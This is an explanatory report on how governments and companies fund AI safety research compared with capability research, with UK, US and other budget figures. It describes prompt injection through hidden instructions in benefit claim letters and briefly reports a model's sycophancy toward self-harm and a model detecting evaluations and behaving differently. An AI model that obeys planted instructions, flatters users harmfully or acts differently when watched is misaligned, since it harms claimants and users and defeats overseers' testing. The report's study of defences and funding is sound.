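# Public funding of AI research: translational safety work and general capability research

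## What is translational AI safety research, and how does it differ from capability research?

Governments fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) through research councils, science agencies, agencies with a practical mission such as health or defence, and state AI institutes. Some of this money goes to capability research, which mainly aims to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, across many tasks. Some goes to safety research, which aims to reduce the harm that AI systems cause or could cause. Safety research ranges from fundamental work on why AI systems behave as they do, with no particular use in view, to translational work, which tries to turn existing research ideas into something that people who build, run or oversee AI systems can use.

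Suppose a science agency can afford one more project and has two proposals left. Both concern AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, at a government office that decides disability benefit claims. In the first, a university team wants to train an agent that handles long claims from start to finish at a third of today's computing cost. In the second, another team wants to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent the office already has. A letter attached to a claim can contain a hidden instruction to approve the payment, and the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A detector for such instructions already works in the laboratory, and the team proposes to run it on the office's real mail for six months and count the hijackings that still succeed.

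The first project would save money in any office that adopted it. The second would produce very little visible benefit, because its value lies in preventing misdirected payments. Neither is obviously the better investment, and the agency can't compare them until it can say what kind of project each one is.

### How developers build a model, and where safety work acts

The agent in both proposals runs on a general-purpose model, a program that learned its behaviour mostly from data and can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large part of the web. This stage takes most of the data and computing power, and the model acquires most of its knowledge during it. In post-training, developers adjust the model with smaller sets of examples and with ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and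 declines certain requests.

Before a benefits office can use a model, someone has to add written instructions, a user interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and, for an agent, tools such as a web browser or access to the claims database. The deployed system consists of the model, these additions, and the staff procedures around them.

Safety work can act at several points in that assembly. Alignment means shaping the model, mostly during training, to behave as its developers intend, which here includes treating a claimant's letter as information and never as an order. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it tends to behave, such as sending it a thousand letters containing planted instructions before anyone relies on it. The detector in the second proposal is a safeguard, a measure in or around the system that prevents or limits harm. Post-deployment monitoring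 would involve checking the agent's decisions for a run of odd approvals. Human oversight means that the caseworker must approve large payments and can switch the agent off.

Who has to adopt a safety technique depends on where in the system it acts. Only the developer can change a model's pretraining data, but an office that uses the model can add a detector itself. Filters and detectors added around an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, offer little protection against misuse because users can run their own copy without them. The remaining protections are those the developer built into the model, and further training can undo some of those too.

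### Where the word "translational" comes from

The term "translational" comes from medicine. Cancer researchers used it occasionally in the 1990s for work that spanned disciplines, according to *How 3D Printing Is Reshaping Translational Research*. By the end of the decade, medical scientists and health officials worried that discoveries were accumulating without helping patients. Studies estimated that it took 17 to 24 years for 14% of discoveries to enter everyday practice. In June 2000, a new Clinical Research Roundtable at the US Institute of Medicine met to discuss the problem. In 2003, according to *Global informetric perspective studies on translational medical research*, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) included "translational medicine" in the agency's Roadmap.

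Translation at first had two steps, from laboratory bench to bedside and from bedside to community. Researchers have since divided the path more finely. Surkis, Hogle and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program*, agreed definitions across five US research centres for a version with five stages:

- **T0**, basic research: the mechanisms of health and disease, including work on cells and animals.
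- **T1**, translation to humans: proof of concept and small first trials, mainly for safety.
- **T2**, translation to patients: larger controlled trials of whether a treatment works.
- **T3**, translation to practice: clinical guidelines, comparisons of treatments in ordinary clinics, and studies of why patients don't get the care that guidelines recommend.
- **T4**, translation to communities: effects on the health of whole populations.

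A funder can sort its spending this way. *Advancing research translation in addiction and pain* (Sawyer-Morris, Ulukaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 923 projects in a $3 billion NIH programme on addiction and pain, placing 302 in T0 or T1 and 621 in T2 to T4. As an example of how long the later stages can take, it reports that buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, took 56 years to get from discovery to mainstream use.

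The stages are harder to apply consistently than their definitions suggest. When Surkis and colleagues gave coders the written definitions and a set of papers, all the coders agreed on between 0 and 14% of the papers. A checklist of 34 plain questions, such as whether the research involves animals or is a Phase I trial, raised that to 31%. Unanimity among seven or more coders is a harsh standard, and when only two institutions coded each paper, they agreed on 64%. Still, coders disagreed this much even in medicine, which has had decades and a settled sequence of clinical trials to work with. Specific questions about what a study does worked much better than general descriptions of its type, and that approach is worth copying.

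Engineers instead rate how finished a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* traces the scale to Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher who conceived seven levels in 1974; NASA moved to nine in the 1990s. At level 1, somebody sees a possible application in a scientific result. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels*, laboratory demonstrations come around level 4, and at level 9 the technology works inside a larger product in its intended environment. Saw-toothed jet nozzles that reduce noise went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

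The scale is awkward for AI safety in two ways. First, an engineer who proposes a major improvement to a level 9 device starts again at level 1. Developers can replace the model underneath a safeguard within months, and it isn't clear whether a detector tuned to the old model keeps its level. Second, the scale doesn't measure harm, so a smoke alarm and a landmine can both be at level 9.

Both schemes place research along a line, a model that the political scientist Donald Stokes argued was wrong in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He traced it to Vannevar Bush, who led American science in the Second World War and whose 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, held that basic research proceeds without thought of practical ends and that technology follows from it. Louis Pasteur's work does not fit on a line from basic to applied research. It belongs at both ends, because he wanted a fundamental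 understanding of microbes and studied them in spoiled wine, diseased silkworms and rabies.

Stokes therefore asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether a use inspires it. Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom without a use in mind. Thomas Edison worked toward practical uses and did not seek fundamental understanding. He once noted an odd effect in a heated filament but went back to making lamps instead of investigating it, and so perhaps missed the discovery of the electron. Pasteur sought fundamental understanding in research that was also inspired by use.

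Technology can produce the phenomena that fundamental research tries to explain. Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model* gives the example of the physicist Irving Langmuir, who won a Nobel Prize for explaining surfaces that nobody had seen until General Electric manufactured them in electronic components. The point applies especially well to AI, since nobody could ask why a language model obeys an instruction hidden in a letter until there were models that read letters. Even fundamental safety research therefore often studies commercial products, so a project's closeness to deployed systems is a poor guide to whether it is translational.

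### A working definition for AI

AI research has no agreed equivalent of these schemes, though people have proposed many. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts NASA's scale to autonomous systems and lists other scales for algorithms, data, machine learning, manufacturing, commercialisation and human readiness. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) comes closest to something a funder could apply. Each level has a formal review with its own documents and code standards, and a system takes the level of its least mature part, so a polished detector on a half-finished agent counts as half-finished. The levels come with ethics checklists, but they measure maturity, and a system could reach the highest level without making anyone safer.

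In this report, translational safety research means research meant to turn a known idea into a risk-reducing technique, tool or procedure that people use in a deployed AI system or in overseeing one. The definition comes with three tests, based on the lesson of the medical checklist.

The proposal has a *named adopter*, the developer, operator, regulator or public body that must take up the technique for it to have any effect. A proposal that promises its results to "the community" does not meet this test. The UK government's AI Security Institute already plans some of its work around specific adopters. *Our Research Agenda* lists who should receive the institute's findings (officials, international partners and the companies that build the most advanced models). One example in the agenda is a set of cyber requests, sorted into harmful and harmless on balance, to inform companies' decisions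 about what their models should refuse.

A *trial under conditions of use* tests the technique on real inputs, with the staff, time pressure and hostile outsiders it would meet in service. Such trials are needed because laboratory results transfer badly. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of its GPT-4o model had become so eager to agree with users that it affirmed some users' self-harm.

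A translational safety project measures reduced harm by counting something that should fall, such as completed hijackings per thousand letters. It also counts false alarms. Some harms are too rare or too serious to count, so the project has to use a proxy, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past a safeguard. A proxy is weaker evidence because attackers may be willing to put in that time.

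The tests apply to what a project proposes to do, so a detector can pass all of them and still not work in the office. Passing the tests also doesn't make a project better than one that fails them. Research into why models treat data as instructions might be worth far more than another detector.

"Safety" is as hard to define as "translational". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found eight types of risk, the most common being noise and outliers in data. That is a problem of ordinary reliability engineering, whereas many people now associate "safety" with the fear of runaway machines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the literature on AI safety with that on AI ethics, which has dealt more with injustice and with harms that have already happened. It classed 95.4% of the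 3,555 papers it studied as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields, although the fields share problems such as transparency and compete for the same funds. A funder that calls for "AI safety" research is therefore choosing a research community as well as a subject, perhaps without meaning to.

The mix of topics within safety research has also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The most theoretical group, on the foundations of agency, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. These are shares of a growing total, so they don't show that theoretical work stopped. They don't show a boom in translational research either. A paper that breaks a chatbot's safeguards is about a deployed system,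 but it passes none of the three tests unless somebody intends to repair the safeguards and check the repair in the deployed system.

### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest recent attempt to map the field is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from AI companies, state institutes, universities and civil society. The document updates a 2025 edition that, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, reflected the priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries.

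The writers began with research proposals from other recent lists of priorities and from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, looking for points of broad agreement. The contributors agreed on a list but not on which items matter most. Because they work on AI safety, they were unlikely to conclude that the field needs less research.

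The list has four areas. Risk assessment covers methods for estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, including model evaluations, field studies of users and audits of the company that runs the model. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system in operation and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience covers what everyone else can do to withstand failures and misuse, such as reporting incidents or patching vulnerable software faster. It became a separate area only in 2026, when the contributors concluded after a year of growing incidents that prevention would not be enough.

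These areas follow the life of a system, from testing to aftermath, and cut straight across the line between fundamental and translational work. Under development, for example, stands research on the inner workings of models, whose practical value the contributors still regard as unclear. Under resilience stand techniques for labelling AI-generated images and text, where by their account the largest barrier is getting companies to agree on a standard and build it in. Money for the first buys understanding. The second mostly needs an adopter. (The Consensus also groups its priorities by area of harm, from cyberattacks to child safety.)

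The Consensus covers only technical work that makes general-purpose AI systems more trustworthy, rather than merely more powerful. It offers no test for separating this work from capability research, and it acknowledges that the two can overlap. Its example is scalable oversight, a family of methods for letting people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. A company that can supervise a stronger system can also build one, possibly beyond what people can reliably monitor. The Consensus also warns against "safetywashing", which means citing safety as the motive for work that adds no net safety.

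The distinction rests on a project's main aim, which a funder has to infer from the plan. The funder can ask whether the applicants would count the project a success if it made the system safer but no more capable. They would for the hijacking detector, but not for the cheaper agent.

### Six projects on two axes

The table applies the definitions to six invented projects, starting with the two proposals from the benefits office. The first two tests are the same for capability projects, but an improvement in performance or cost replaces the measure of harm.

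| Project | Safety or capability? | Fundamental or translational? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the hijacking detector on the office's real post for six months | Safety | Translational |
| Train a cheaper agent for long claims and install it in the office | Capability | Translational |
| Find out what inside a model makes it treat text as an order | Safety | Fundamental |
| Explain why larger models need fewer examples to learn a task | Capability | Fundamental |
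| Make a general-purpose model more factual and better at logic | Disputed | Fundamental |
| Find out when a model behaves differently because it has noticed a test | Safety | Disputed |

Each of the agency's two proposals has an adopter and a trial in the same office, and they differ only in what they measure. An agency that sees its choice as one between basic and applied science would miss this.

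The factuality project is hard to place on the first axis. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, lists better factuality and logical reasoning in general-purpose models among the research areas critical to safety. There is a good case for this, since an agent that invents a medical fact can cause a claimant to lose their income. But a model that reasons better is also better at nearly everything else, including fraud. The Singapore Consensus helps a little by distinguishing false statements that come from incompetence, where the model never formed an accurate assessment, from those that come from dishonesty, where it asserts the opposite of what its internal workings represent as true. Work on dishonesty is fairly clearly safety research, while work on incompetence looks more like capability research with a safety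 benefit, so it is better called dual-use. How often safety work raises capability in practice has to be measured.

The test-detection project is hard to place on the second axis. Some models now detect evaluations and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often mentioned that it was in a test. A state institute that tests models before release would be an obvious adopter of a remedy and would use it in its own test runs, but nobody yet has a dependable remedy to translate into practice. The team would first have to learn which cues models respond to and why, which places the project in the category Stokes called use-inspired basic research, along with Pasteur's work. The project's effect on harm is also hard to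 measure, because a better test prevents harm only if somebody delays or repairs a release because of its results.

A strict reading of the working definition excludes this project, because the project starts from a question rather than a known idea. That is uncomfortable, since the institute could use a good answer within weeks. An agency with a budget reserved for translational work might reasonably interpret "known" loosely when the adopter is already waiting.

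## How much public money goes to AI safety research and to capability research?

No government publishes a total for AI safety research or for capability research. Governments publish budgets for institutes, programmes and supercomputers, so anyone who wants a ratio has to classify those budgets by hand. The classification can change the ratio more than any new spending does. The UK has the most detailed recent figures, and safety makes up 19% or 67% of its latest AI funding package, depending on how the spending is classified.

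The rough scale of spending is clearer. The AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, had a planned budget of £66 million in 2025/26. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the country's research councils, plans to spend about £1.6 billion on AI over four years. The US government has committed more than $5 billion to using AI in science. Only part of the UKRI and US sums is for capability research, and nobody has published how much.

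### The UK package of October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed new AI spending four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the sum of the named items at £621 million.

| Line | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (additional) | 120 | Testing new models, research, technical standards |
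| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Tracking priority pathogens, developing medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents in cyber defence, with a £25 million challenge fund |
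| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investing in UK AI companies |
| Research and development procurement | 60 | Buying research and development through the Sovereign AI programme |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Supporting local businesses and workers' AI skills |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Economic research, over three years |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Chip design skills |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | A prize competition |

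The AI Security Institute's £120 million is 19% of the total. Including the four biosecurity and cyber lines raises the safety share to £415 million, or 67%. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the whole package of roughly £600 million as "security" funding, which would make the safety share 100%.

The dispute is over the biosecurity and cyber funding lines. The vulnerability centre will use AI to look for security flaws in other people's software, and the biosecurity lab will use it to look for pathogens. Both could save many lives, and both may matter more because attackers have AI too. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) includes risks "enabled by advances in AI" in the lab's remit. But neither project makes an AI system behave better or helps anyone supervise one, so the working definition of translational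 safety research leaves both out.

A broader definition would include some of the excluded spending. The vulnerability centre fits quite well under societal resilience in the Singapore Consensus. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures is harder to include even then, because a vaccine works equally well against a pathogen that AI had no part in creating. So 67% is a reasonable estimate of the share of money that helps Britain withstand harms AI could make worse, but a poor estimate of the share that funds AI safety research.

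The 19% could also be too high or too low. Some of the institute's money will pay for routine testing and standards work, which is useful but only partly research. But the Cyber Shield's challenge fund could pay for something like the hijacking detector in the benefits office, which the strict count would exclude.

The 19% for safety also doesn't imply that the other 81% funds capability research. The Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in companies, the academy teaches chip design, and the local partnerships help small firms and train workers. The procurement scheme and the prize might fund some capability research, but very little of the rest fits the definition, so the package can't be used to calculate a ratio of safety research to capability research.

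On budget day, the chancellor, John Healey, announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the package at more than £700 million. Adding the two new items to the earlier list gives £685 million, and the remainder may come from items without a fixed total, such as £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on jobs. The strict share rises to 23% if the new unit counts as safety, and the broad share rises to 70%. The unit will monitor AI systems after deployment, and it is not yet known how much of its work will be research.

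These totals exclude the companies' contributions to the biosecurity lab. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office added these to the government's £100 million and described the lab as having backing of up to £300 million. Two thirds of that is in-kind. Credits are valued at the price the company charges for its model, and such prices have been falling quickly across the industry. Unlike cash, credits also can't be used to pay the lab's staff.

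### The rest of the UK's AI budget

The October package consists mostly of additions to budgets that already existed. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, had published planned research budgets a year earlier, and UKRI followed with a breakdown in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The main AI lines, in millions of pounds, are these:

| Planned budget | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Four years |
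|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, before the October addition | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| UKRI, AI research for government and social priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| UKRI, AI support for innovative companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| UKRI, national supercomputing service at Edinburgh | 240 | 240 | 135 | 135 | 750 |

Under these plans, the institute's budget would fall from £66 million to £60 million and stay there. DSIT described that level as enough to maintain current operations. UKRI's two AI lines together would more than double, from £244 million to £524 million. UKRI would spend about four times as much on AI as the institute in the first year and almost nine times as much in the last.

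The October money makes this less stark. It adds £120 million to the £240 million, a 50% increase, and if it all falls within the same four years, the institute will average £90 million a year. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, so that average is a guess.

UKRI's £1.6 billion is the closest thing in the British budget to a line for capability research, but it also pays for other work. It covers six priority areas. One is advancing the technology, which is mostly capability research. The others are the use of AI in research, skills, business innovation, data and computing infrastructure, and "responsible and trustworthy AI". When UKRI announced the strategy, it named explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems among the fields it wants to support, and both could produce safety techniques. Counting the full £1.6 billion as capability funding therefore overstates the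 total, but UKRI could disclose how much it allots to responsible AI and has not done so.

Some AI research also falls outside these budget lines. UKRI has £3.3 billion over the four years for projects that researchers propose themselves, of which £1.17 billion goes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Some of those projects will be about machine learning, and some about its safety, but the budget is not labelled as AI funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has £1.22 billion over the same years for all subjects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is safety research, but it appears in neither the institute's budget nor the October package.

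Computing is the largest item and the hardest to classify as safety or capability research, because the same supercomputer can train larger models and test safeguards. Besides the Edinburgh machine, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. The Edinburgh machine's funding is also £750 million, but the matching figures don't show that it is the same money. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This is an in-kind contribution to safety research, but the £1.5 billion is the value of the whole facility, and a safety budget would need to count only the hours the institute uses.

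The same money is also reported more than once. The institute's £240 million appears in DSIT's plan and again in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, where it is part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. UKRI promised up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer in its strategy, but all three had been announced earlier, according to UKRI's notes. Adding up the figures in British press releases could easily give twice the real budget.

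### Plans and actual spending

All the figures so far are for money that ministers or agencies intend to spend. DSIT and UKRI both warn that their figures are a guide and may not match the year-end accounts. DSIT has also given itself more freedom to move money out of programmes that underspend or underperform.

DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). That is more than all the named lines of the October package combined. The figure covers everything the department does, so it is not evidence that AI safety in particular received less than planned. But a £60 million difference between two announced AI budgets is small compared with the department's ordinary underspending.

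Figures given as "up to" an amount require similar caution. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, has backing of "up to £500 million", according to DSIT's annual report, but this maximum gives little indication of how much has been paid out. The October package adds £60 million to the fund, which opened only in April 2026.

### The United States

The largest recent American commitment is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House launched it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that federal agencies would put in $5 billion (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. *White House steers $5 billion toward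 AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

Much of the $5 billion may not be new money. Kratsios said it would come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. At the same hearing, members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in grants the NSF was holding up, and about large gaps between planned and actual allocations for 2026. The commitment is therefore partly a decision to fund AI-assisted science instead of other work. Kovac does not say how many years the $5 billion covers, so it cannot be compared with an annual budget.

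Annual figures for the United States are older. Based on federal budget documents, Stanford University's AI Index put non-defence agencies' AI research and development at about $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2023. The NSF has put its share at more than $700 million a year. Its most clearly labelled safety programme of that period, on safe learning-enabled systems, had $20 million, partly from philanthropy.

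The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the closest American counterpart to the UK's institute. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced AI Next in 2018, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. AI Next covered new capabilities as well as explainability and resistance to attack, so its total, like UKRI's £1.6 billion, combines capability and safety research.

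The $5 billion for Genesis is 500 times the $10 million for NIST, but this ratio is not a reliable comparison of US spending on AI capabilities and safety. The Genesis figure is a 2026 commitment of unstated length, while the NIST figure is a ceiling for the single year 2024. The NIST figure also excludes all safety grants from the NSF and DARPA, and Genesis is mostly not capability research.

### Why AI for science is not the same as capability research

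A Genesis project that used an existing model to search for battery materials would succeed if it found a good material, even if the model became no more capable. The same is true of projects funded by the British money for AI in science, which starts with drug discovery.

Some fraction of Genesis is dual-use or simply capability research. Developers can train models on a large, clean dataset of chemical reactions, new facilities add computing power, and the methods behind a scientific agent that plans its own experiments may transfer to other agents. Someone could estimate that fraction by reading the 278 project plans, but not from the headline figure alone.

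Research that uses AI only as a tool has to be treated the same way in the safety and capability totals. If paying for AI to find a drug isn't capability research, then paying for AI to find a pathogen isn't AI safety research, because both produce results in biology. Anyone who counts the biosecurity lab as safety research because it uses AI to reduce a danger has little basis for objecting when someone else counts Genesis as capability research because it uses AI to make discoveries. A strict definition excludes both, which makes the known public total for capability research much smaller than the headline figures and the total for safety research smaller too.

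### Other governments

Canada's figures are unusually easy to compare because one budget contained both safety funding and other AI spending. In April 2024 the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million (about 2%) for a safety institute. Most of the rest, C$2 billion, was for computing. As with the British package, not all of the remaining 98% was for capability research. The total and the safety funding both cover several years.

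The European Commission says it invests around €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. This includes deployment and skills as well as research, and the Commission does not say how much goes to safety. Singapore announced in January 2026 that it would spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research up to 2030. Its safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million, though the centre also works on privacy and other kinds of trust in data.

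China publishes no comparable total. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used budget documents for 2018 to estimate that public spending on AI research and development, including military work, was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. This estimate can't support a claim about how China divides its money today, because the top of the range is about four times the bottom and the data predate the rise of large language models.

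### Companies and philanthropy

Companies spend far more than public funders, although the most quoted figures are for capital spending rather than research. In February 2026, the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft implied roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year. Most of that buys data centres and chips, much of it to serve customers. A closer measure of research spending is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development, including experiments and training runs. That figure covers only one company and excludes salaries, but it is more than twice what UKRI plans to spend on AI over four years.

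Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, and their promises are no more reliable than a government's. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control much more capable systems. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team never received it. Even if companies published accurate figures, safety spending would be hard to separate from capability spending, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product.

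Philanthropic funding is much smaller than company spending, but it is on the same scale as public safety budgets. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has made a single grant of $160 million to the organisation Resolution. That is £120 million at the exchange rate used in press reports of the British package, which equated £600 million with $800 million. The grant matches the entire October addition to the AI Security Institute's funding. A count of government money alone will therefore understate how much safety research is already funded.

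### The share of papers, and the ratios people quote

Public funding is hard to sort into safety and capability research, so people often count papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown, found that about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety papers was growing quickly from a low base.

The 2% figure is a fair guide to what academics write about but a much weaker guide to spending. A paper about a flaw in a chatbot may cost a student's stipend and some computing credits, while a paper about a new frontier model may describe a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, so 2% of papers could be well under 2% of spending. Companies also keep some of their most expensive capability research unpublished, which further lowers safety's true share of spending. But a wide definition of safety raises the share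 by including ordinary reliability engineering, which many people who quote the 2% wouldn't have in mind.

More dramatic ratios have a weaker basis. One claim, repeated in talks and interviews and usually credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that the world spends 2,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. It is generally given without a year, a currency or a list of what each figure includes. A sound calculation could give dozens to one or thousands to one, depending on whether the larger figure includes data centres and whether the smaller one includes safety staff inside companies. The claim that the world spends 1% to 3% of its AI research money on safety seems to come from published estimates of safety's share of papers, which match that range and were apparently repeated as a share of spending.

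These claims are very probably right that safety research gets less money. Every set of figures above shows less funding for safety than for other work once biosecurity and cyber defence are excluded, and the company figures would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to reverse that. But a funder who wants to argue for a specific increase would do better to cite budget figures, such as £60 million a year against £524 million, and to say what each includes.

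## What can public money add when companies already spend far more?

A funder that judges a grant by its results can take credit for work that a company would have done anyway. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. Suppose the hijacking detector prevents 200 misdirected payments a year at the benefits office. If the agent's supplier would have added an equally good detector 18 months later, the grant prevented only about 300 misdirected payments in total. If the supplier would never have built one, because benefits offices are a small market with unusual mail, every misdirected payment the detector prevents is due to the grant.

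The cheaper agent also has to pass the additionality test, which people can easily end up applying only to research they already dislike. The university team promises to cut computing costs to a third, but commercial prices have been falling quickly, and a company may sell an agent that cheap before the team finishes. The project could then meet all its targets and save the office nothing.

Besides affecting when results arrive, public money can get results published that a company would have kept secret, or pay for research on questions that no company wants answered. For example, a company could spend a thousand times as much as a government on AI and still spend nothing on studying how agents read handwritten letters in Welsh.

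### The scale of company spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years ago. At this rate the four companies spend about as much in a day as UKRI plans to spend on AI in four years.

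Since much of that capacity serves customers, a single developer's accounts are a better guide to research spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that share holds for Anthropic, it spent about $6.5 billion on research, model development and other internal uses in six months, about three times UKRI's four-year AI budget. The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

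A government with a few hundred million a year can't do much for general capability research by adding to total spending. The same may be true of safety research. Gan's model assumes a developer that puts 5% of its compute into safety. At that share, Anthropic's compute bill would include about $450 million for safety in half a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million for all of 2025/26. If the difference in scale alone made public research pointless, that would apply to both safety and capability research.

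### Do public grants draw in private research or displace it?

Public research money can also lead companies to spend more on their own research, which is called crowding in, or less, which is called crowding out. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019; published in a journal in 2025) measured this effect in 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and in French firms between 1980 and 2015.

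Comparing subsidised industries with unsubsidised ones would mislead, because governments may back industries that are already thriving or support those that are struggling. Moretti and colleagues avoided this problem by using defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. Some industries, such as aerospace, always depend on defence money far more than others, such as textiles. The economists multiplied each national change in defence research spending by an industry's usual share of it, which gave them a predicted change in public funding that had little to do with the industry's own prospects.

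In the OECD data, a 10% rise in public funding raised an industry's privately funded research by about 5% the following year. For an average industry, that meant about $6 of extra private research per public dollar, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly $1 to $11. Among individual French firms, each public euro brought in €0.85 of private research spending. The interval for that estimate just includes zero, but it excludes a fall of a full euro, so even this weaker result is evidence against public money completely displacing private money.

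The $6 figure doesn't carry over to AI, and the reason is arithmetical. The study estimates an elasticity of 0.518, meaning that a 1% rise in public funding goes with a rise of about half a percent in private funding. The dollar effect is:

extra private research per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

In the average industry, private research spending was about 12 times public spending, which gives the figure of $6 per public dollar. In US aerospace in 2002, companies spent only slightly more than the government, and the same formula gives 64 cents. If companies outspent the government by 1,000 to one, the formula would give an absurd $518. The elasticity describes industries in which public money was a noticeable part of the total, unlike in frontier AI.

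The mechanisms behind crowding in may be a better guide than the number. Moretti and colleagues suggest that a grant can make a company's other projects worthwhile by covering a fixed cost, such as a laboratory. It can also produce knowledge that other firms build on, or help firms that can't borrow enough. A developer with a $567 billion compute plan can pay for its own laboratory and doesn't seem short of credit, so for the largest companies only the spread of knowledge is likely to matter. A start-up that makes monitoring tools for hospitals could benefit in all three ways.

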